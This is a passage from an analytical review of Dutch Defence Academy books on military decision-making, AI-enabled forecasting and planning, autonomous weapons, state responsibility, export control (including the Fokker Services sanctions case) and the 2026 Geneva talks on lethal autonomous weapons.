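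Zilincik and Duyvesteyn apply this to the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani on 3 January 2020. The US government said the strike was meant to deter future Iranian attacks. They searched press reports and expert commentary for words about emotions, and also inferred emotions from the circumstances. They found fear, anger and happiness in both countries. With all three emotions on each side, their model could explain almost any response. They treat Iran's limited missile attack on American positions in Iraq as evidence of fear, but a regime that had calmly weighed the consequences of a war might have done the same. They also write that the attack caused no casualties. It killed nobody, but the Pentagon later diagnosed brain injuries in more than 100 soldiers.

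Lindelauf cites both chapters at the start of his own as evidence that people make poor decisions and need analytical help. This reading fits Bijlsma's chapter better than that of Zilincik and Duyvesteyn, who argue that people cannot make any decision without emotions, because emotions make them care about the consequences.

Formal analysis may well help a government notice its own biases, but it helps less with an opponent's. If humiliation makes giving way worth −12 to B in the chicken game where mutual attack is worth −10, B will attack whatever A does, and A's best response is to hold back. Game theory can handle this case once A knows how B feels, but A has to learn that from people who understand B.

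### Data and human judgement in the 2022 volume

Pijpers and colleagues' volume is about more ordinary decisions. Its 14 chapters and epilogue cover the organisation of the armed forces, decision support, and operations. Many topics are practical, such as predicting when a ship's generators will fail or using biometric data abroad. Three of the chapters on decisions deal most directly with what people should leave to software.

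André Hoogstrate's chapter on forecasting distinguishes methods based on human judgement, methods based on a theory of how something works, and methods that only look for patterns in data. He compares them with three phases of AI described by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In the first phase, people write the rules. Military decision-support systems began this way in the 1970s, relying on intricate decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). In the second phase, software learns statistical patterns. In the third, on which Hoogstrate thought research had only just begun, software builds models that explain a situation and reasons about them.

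Hoogstrate uses plus signs to rank how much each development should help each kind of forecasting. Larger volumes of data mostly help the methods that look for patterns, while more varied data help human judges, who can make associations between very different sources. The ranking is his own judgement and isn't based on measurements. It is also partly out of date, because the language models in Payne's simulations, which predicted a rival's next move, already do some of what Hoogstrate placed in the third phase.

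Hoogstrate connects forecasting with autonomy. Statistical learning can help a vehicle avoid a wall, but he thinks predicting an enemy's behaviour requires the third phase. Whether humans can safely be out of the loop will depend partly on how confidently a system can forecast without their help, and it is hard to know when that confidence is justified. Analysts normally test a method on data they have held back, which works only if the future resembles the past. Hoogstrate admits that this is nearly always an assumption, and it is particularly risky in war. He notes that a single wrong coordinate in a military operation can kill many people, while a marketing campaign can still work with wrong coordinates for a fifth of its customers.

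Tess Horlings, Lindelauf and Sebastiaan Rietjens reviewed research on information overload and applied it to military intelligence. They describe an upside-down U-shaped curve, in which decisions improve as the information load rises, up to a point, and then get worse. The load people experience depends on the amount of information, how complex it is and what help they have. An organisation can therefore use more data without overwhelming its analysts if it improves its staff's skills, working practices and software together. They found that collection often outpaces analysis and that new software often fails because it does not fit the way people work. Most of the uses of AI they discuss were not yet in operation.

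They too mention Pearl Harbor, but as a case of important signals lost among irrelevant ones, whereas Bijlsma argues that officers dismissed signals that did not fit their beliefs. Good filtering software can reduce the noise, but if it learns from what analysts found relevant in the past, it may also learn to discard whatever they did not expect.

The third chapter, by Lindelauf, Herman Monsuur and Mark Voskuijl, is about planning helicopter missions. Crews still do much of this by hand. Experienced aviators pick attack positions, loadmasters calculate weight and balance, and planners study maps to find a route. The chapter proposes that software should choose the number and type of helicopters, distribute the load, find an attack position and then work out the route, first between waypoints and then in detail. The user would choose from several finished plans. This would save time, especially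 on complex missions with many helicopters, but it would also give the software a large influence over the decision, because the user would see only the plans that scored well. Somebody has to decide beforehand how much extra danger is acceptable to save fuel or time, and a busy commander might never learn what that person chose.

Pijpers and colleagues end with a warning from the historians Henk de Jong and Floribert Baudet that numbers need to be combined with knowledge of the particular war. Their example is Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary who relied on statistics to manage the Vietnam War. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* uses the same example to discuss AI planning tools. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead, but the count could keep rising while they were losing the war, so software trained to maximise it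 would have made them more efficient at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Area denial and swarms in the 2026 volume

Dado and colleagues' volume has 16 chapters, on subjects including hypersonic weapons, microwave weapons against drones, deliberate flooding, cyberspace and self-defence zones in outer space. In the introduction, Hamans, Gouw and colleagues argue that anti-access and area denial has grown from a way of keeping enemy forces out of a region into a way of coercing whole societies. They write that tanks, missiles and trained troops remain crucial for deterrence but are "no longer sufficient on their own", because an attacker can go around them and because they depend on vulnerable civilian networks.

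The main example is the sabotage of the Bremanger dam in Norway in April 2025. Somebody opened a floodgate, and 500 litres of water a second escaped unnoticed for hours. Norwegian authorities treated it as a state-sponsored attack. The sabotage supports the point that an army cannot protect everything, but neither the dam nor the attacker was keeping anyone out of an area. If the term covers sabotage and disinformation as well as missiles that keep ships away from a coast, it is hard to see what hostile acts it excludes.

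The introduction also cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 31 per cent of respondents lacked confidence in their country's ability to manage a major cyber incident, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. The increase is modest, and the survey does not show that sabotage caused it. The problem is also not entirely new, as Pijpers and colleagues point out that both sides in the Cold War tried to influence each other's societies by persuasion and manipulation. Still, the advice to make power grids and water systems harder to disrupt is sensible, because this is deterrence by denial, which is well suited to the grey zone.

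Chapter 8, by Voskuijl and colleagues, is about how a defender facing a swarm attack should decide which drones to track and which to shoot first. Suppose a gun needs 15 seconds for each drone, and three drones will arrive in 20, 30 and 40 seconds. The gun can stop only two of them. If it always fires at the nearest, the third gets through, which is a poor choice if the first drone is an unarmed decoy and the third carries a large warhead. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) approaches this kind of problem with software that learns by trial and error. But an attacker who learns the defender's rule can build decoys that look dangerous, so the defender may need to be somewhat unpredictable, like the police in the patrol game.

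Lindelauf also wrote chapter 9, *When Models Meet War*, with two co-authors. It covers the robustness of AI and operations research, the mathematics of planning with limited means. A model is robust if it still gives useful answers when its data or assumptions are somewhat wrong. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) reports that AI has begun to support real operations, but lists robustness, security and the difficulty of explaining results among the problems that still limit its use. The patrol game is not robust, since the best plan reverses if the smugglers care about what they land and not about what they lose. In a contested region, errors in the data are also unlikely to be random, because the opponent will jam sensors and plant decoys where a mistake would do the most damage.

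## Control over weapons and over the arms trade

If a decoy or a jammed sensor leads a weapon to hit an unintended target, lawyers will ask who had control of it. The Defence Academy's books use "control" in three senses. A person controls the use of a weapon, a state controls its armed forces and is responsible for what they do, and a state controls which weapons its firms may sell abroad. *Military Operations and the Notion of Control under International Law* (Voetelink, Ducheine and colleagues, 2020), the book in honour of Terry Gill, also distinguishes legal control, such as the tests for holding a state responsible, from factual control, such as physical command of troops or airspace. Factual control often has legal consequences. For example, a state that holds detainees abroad may acquire human rights duties towards them.

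Suppose a firm in state C sells state A a loitering weapon similar to the Harpy. A crew from state A launches it towards a valley where state B has air-defence radars. Four hours later, the weapon destroys a civilian weather radar whose signal matches one on its target list, killing two technicians. The crew did not choose that radar or know it was there.

Whether the crew exercised control depends on how large an area they set before the launch, how long they let the weapon search and what they then knew about other radars nearby. A's responsibility starts from the fact that its own soldiers launched the weapon. C's export control depends on what its officials knew when they licensed the sale, perhaps years earlier. A may therefore be responsible even if its crew were careful, and C may have broken an arms embargo even if the weapon had hit the right radar.

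The three senses partly overlap. If engineers in C wrote the list of signals and still update it, they help decide what the weapon attacks, although they do not belong to A's forces.

### Human control before and after a launch

In *'Autonomous' Weapons and Human Control*, Van den Boogaard and Roorda (2021) put "autonomous" in quotation marks because they reject it as a way of framing the problem. The word directs attention to how much the machine does by itself. They think this has made the whole debate "too narrow and misguided", because human control must apply to the effects of using force.

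Existing law requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, take precautions to spare civilians and avoid weapons whose effects they cannot limit. Van den Boogaard and Roorda argue that these duties fall on people, who can fulfil them through decisions made before, during and even after the use of a weapon. On their argument, a weapon that selects its own target can be lawful, provided those decisions keep its effects within the law.

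Roorda had described the decisions in more detail in a 2015 chapter on NATO's targeting process. Commanders set objectives, staff study possible targets and compare weapons, a commander approves the attack and assigns forces, a unit plans and carries out the mission, and analysts assess the result. The weapon acts alone only during part of the mission. In a 2015 article, Van den Boogaard examined the proportionality rule, which prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. He concluded that autonomous weapons could not assess proportionality by themselves at the operational or strategic level, so people would have to.

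If this is right, a ban on a type of technology targets the wrong thing. It could outlaw a weapon that is harmless to civilians when used on the open sea, and it would do nothing about a careless attack with an ordinary bomb.

Dutch policy has rested on similar reasoning. In 2015 two bodies that advise the government on foreign affairs and international law argued that people keep meaningful control in a "wider loop", which includes choosing the weapon, setting its target criteria and deciding to launch it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) object that this leaves the weapon unrestrained after deployment, which they find especially troubling around civilians. They also do not want one strict rule for every weapon, since looser supervision may be enough for a system that only shoots down incoming missiles.

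Their objection is stronger the longer a weapon searches. Suppose a civilian radar that matches the weapon's target list is switched on somewhere in the valley once every 48 hours on average. The chance that this happens during the flight of a shell that takes a minute to land is about 1 in 2,900. For a weapon that searches for six hours, it is about 12 per cent. Even if the crew made the same checks in both cases, those checks are out of date after six hours.

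Van den Boogaard and Roorda can reply that the law already covers this. If the crew cannot limit the effects for six hours, they must choose a shorter search, a smaller area or another weapon. That is a good answer in principle, but existing law sets no maximum time, and a crew under pressure will tend to allow itself too much. A rule limiting time and area would fit their emphasis on effects without banning a technology. The decisions they place after an attack are also less useful than the others, because an investigation may prevent the next mistake but cannot control a strike that has already happened.

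### State responsibility without a guilty commander

Robin Geiß, an international lawyer, wrote the Gill volume's chapter on state control over autonomous weapons. This account follows his April 2016 statement to a United Nations meeting, which shares the chapter's subtitle on risk management and state responsibility. The statement, *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Geiss 2016), starts from the premise that accountability usually depends on control or foresight. As weapons become more autonomous, people have less of both. Geiß denies that this creates an unavoidable gap in accountability, and he rejects holding the robot itself accountable.

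States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons before using them. Geiß thinks that people who would ban autonomous weapons because risks remain after that review go too far, and so do those who would accept the remaining risks. Geiß argues that using such weapons is not unlawful in itself but can be a high-risk activity with "predictable unpredictability", and that a state that gains from taking the risk should be responsible when things go wrong.

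If a member of A's forces decides to launch the weapon, everything it does is attributable to A. Showing that A has broken a rule is harder. Some rules are broken whenever certain facts occur, but others require fault, meaning intent, recklessness or negligence. In the valley, where two technicians died, A may have tested the weapon thoroughly and the crew may have behaved reasonably. The weapon has no mental state, so there may be nobody at fault and therefore no breach of a rule that requires fault.

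Geiß proposes two remedies, which he would ideally combine. One is strict liability, under which A would have to pay without proof of fault, or a reversed burden of proof, under which A would have to show it was not at fault. He cites space law as a precedent. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes a state absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid three million in 1981.

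Strict liability is much harder to apply in war, as Geiß acknowledges. Unlike a satellite, a weapon is built to cause damage, and the law tolerates some civilian harm in an attack on a military target. Someone would still have to decide which deaths were unlawful, or A would have to pay for lawful attacks too. It would also be odd if A owed compensation for a drone's mistake but not for the same honest mistake by a pilot. That might encourage A to use pilots even where the drone would make fewer mistakes.

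His other remedy avoids most of these problems. States would have specific duties to reduce risk before deployment, and would be responsible for neglecting them even if nobody could explain a particular strike. The duties would become stricter as the danger to people increased. For the valley, they might include live monitoring, a device that switches the weapon off after a set time, and software that checks a target twice before attacking. Geiß finds a legal basis in the duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions, but he admits that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable care with a new technology. Until states agree on that, such duties are, in his words, "empty shells". If A did everything required and the technicians still died, these duties would give their families nothing, which is presumably why he also wants strict liability.

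Geiß, Van den Boogaard and Roorda agree more than their conclusions suggest, since they all look to human decisions made before the launch. Van den Boogaard and Roorda use those decisions to show that people can meet their present obligations, while Geiß uses them to hold the state responsible for the consequences and asks for new or clearer obligations.

### Permission to export

The 2021 volume covers the kind of part C played in the valley strike. Beeres and colleagues note that strategists speak of arms control, lawyers of export control and economists of arms export control, though they sometimes mean the same thing. They choose "strategic trade control" as a general term for national and international measures on the movement of military and dual-use goods. They also observe that states increasingly use security rules for economic purposes, as in the trade war between the United States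 and China, and that emerging technologies are making dual-use goods more important.

*International Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2021) describes how sovereign states could traditionally decide for themselves which arms left their territory, and how international law then imposed more and more requirements on their national rules. Voetelink treats the combination of national rules and international requirements as an emerging subdiscipline built from older branches of public international law.

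More than one branch of law governs the sale from C to A. If the UN Security Council has imposed an arms embargo on A, the UN Charter obliges C to refuse. If C has joined the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, it must also refuse when it knows that A would use the weapon for certain grave crimes, and it must assess the risk of serious violations of the laws of war. Trade agreements normally restrict export bans, but they make exceptions for arms and essential security. If the weapon contains American parts, C may also need permission from the US government, which raises the question of how far one country's law can apply in another.

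In a dispute over the Harpy, political pressure gave the United States influence that export law might not have given it. None of these rules was directly involved. Israel sold the weapon to China in the 1990s. When China sent some back for work in 2004, the United States feared an upgrade and objected, although Israel maintained that the weapon contained no American technology. Washington restricted defence cooperation until Israel agreed to tighten its export controls, and Israel passed a new export control law in 2007.

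Beeres and colleagues describe the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on military technology, as the strictest of all. The regulations also bind foreign armed forces that use American equipment, so both the Dutch Ministry of Defence and its suppliers have to comply.

### Compliance, integrity and Fokker Services

Compliance means following the applicable rules. Integrity is harder to define, and Beeres and colleagues treat it as the condition that makes compliance work. An organisation with integrity considers its own principles before selling to a suspicious customer, without waiting for a public outcry. They add that there is no set way to combine the two, because the right relation depends on the organisation.

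A company could obtain every licence for the sale to A and still lack integrity if it said nothing despite knowing that A's crews were careless. The editors' account is less helpful when a principle conflicts with a rule. If someone sincerely believes that a sanction is unjust, "depends on the organisation" does not help them decide whether to obey it.

The volume's clearest case is Fokker Services, a Dutch aircraft maintenance company. In their chapter on it, Ben Klappe and Mark Keunen count 1,153 shipments of aircraft parts that violated US sanctions between late 2005 and late 2010, 1,112 to Iran and 41 to Sudan. The parts came from the United States or had been repaired there, so the company needed American licences, which it did not have.

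Employees hid the destinations. They withheld aircraft tail numbers or gave American repair shops false ones, and deleted references to Iran from documents. One repair order listed a part as coming from a Portuguese airline's aircraft when it belonged to Iran Air. The company kept a "blacklist" of American firms that checked exports closely, and took its business elsewhere. It also hid records when American aviation inspectors visited its Dutch warehouse.

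Fokker Services agreed to pay $21 million, half in a criminal settlement and half in a civil one. The company also had to adopt a compliance programme and train its staff, and a board member lost his job. The company and the US government announced the agreement in June 2014, though Klappe and Keunen date it to 2015. In February 2015 a federal judge refused to approve the criminal settlement because he thought it far too lenient, but an appeals court overruled him the following year.

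Klappe and Keunen blame the example set by senior managers, the conduct of middle managers and the lack of a formal compliance programme. Their evidence suggests that the lack of a programme mattered least. People in the compliance and legal department knew about the schemes, and whoever compiled the blacklist must have understood the rules, so more training would have taught them little. In this respect the case supports the editors' view that compliance depends on integrity, though some employees may have told themselves that they were keeping old airliners safe to fly.

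The two authors also suspect that the company weighed the likely fine against its income, and they cite annual revenues of 769 million euros in 2012 and 758 million in 2014. Those figures appear to cover the whole Fokker group, so a better comparison is the income from the illegal sales, which was about $21 million, the same as the penalty. If the profit on those sales was, say, $4 million, the penalty would deter a purely calculating company only if it put its chance of being caught above 19 per cent. All deterrence by punishment depends in this way on the target's own estimate of the risk.

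### The talks in Geneva and the Dutch position

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of armed conflict applies to them. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. A Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the convention's Group of Governmental Experts from 2024 to 2026. In early September 2026 the group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. The Dutch foreign minister announced the result, as Arab News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

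In den Bosch summarised the elements for the parties the following week, in a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include a working definition, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. In a United Nations transcript of the final negotiations, he also said that personnel who have identified a particular formation have determined the targets themselves. A weapon can fall within the definition if personnel give it a class of targets and it decides which members to attack, as the weapon in the valley does with its list of signals.

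The states disagreed about what they had accepted. Türkiye said that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant, direct human control. Russia saw no convincing case for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the removal of important paragraphs at the last minute.

The International Committee of the Red Cross had already found gaps in the July draft. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for other autonomous weapons to be limited to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. An army may use a civilian bus to carry troops in the morning and return it to civilian use by noon, and a weapon launched at dawn would not detect the change.

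The parties met again in November to decide what to do next. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that wanted binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States and others opposed a mandate to negotiate them. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the meeting ended early on 21 November without such a mandate, but that the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed an agreement to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the weapons. These two outcomes are consistent if the states agreed to draft rules without agreeing to make them binding.

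The Netherlands has moved some way from relying on existing law alone. After advisers came to consider further regulation necessary, the Dutch government (2022) told parliament in a letter that it preferred to keep working through the Geneva convention, where all the relevant military powers are represented. In 2025 it told a UN committee, in *UNGA 1C80*, that "clear and technology-agnostic measures are needed" where the present law falls short. Its wish for measures that do not depend on a technology is close to the view of van den Boogaard and Roorda, who put much less weight on gaps in the law.

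The Geneva text draws on both chapters' approaches. The July draft prohibited uses whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. This is the kind of control van den Boogaard and Roorda have in mind, though they would object to a separate set of rules for autonomous weapons. The draft's requirements for testing and predictability are closer to Geiß's duties to reduce risk. In den Bosch's summary does not include strict liability.

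Under an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), states should not transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. That would not have stopped C's sale, because A could have used the same weapon lawfully in a place with no civilian radars.
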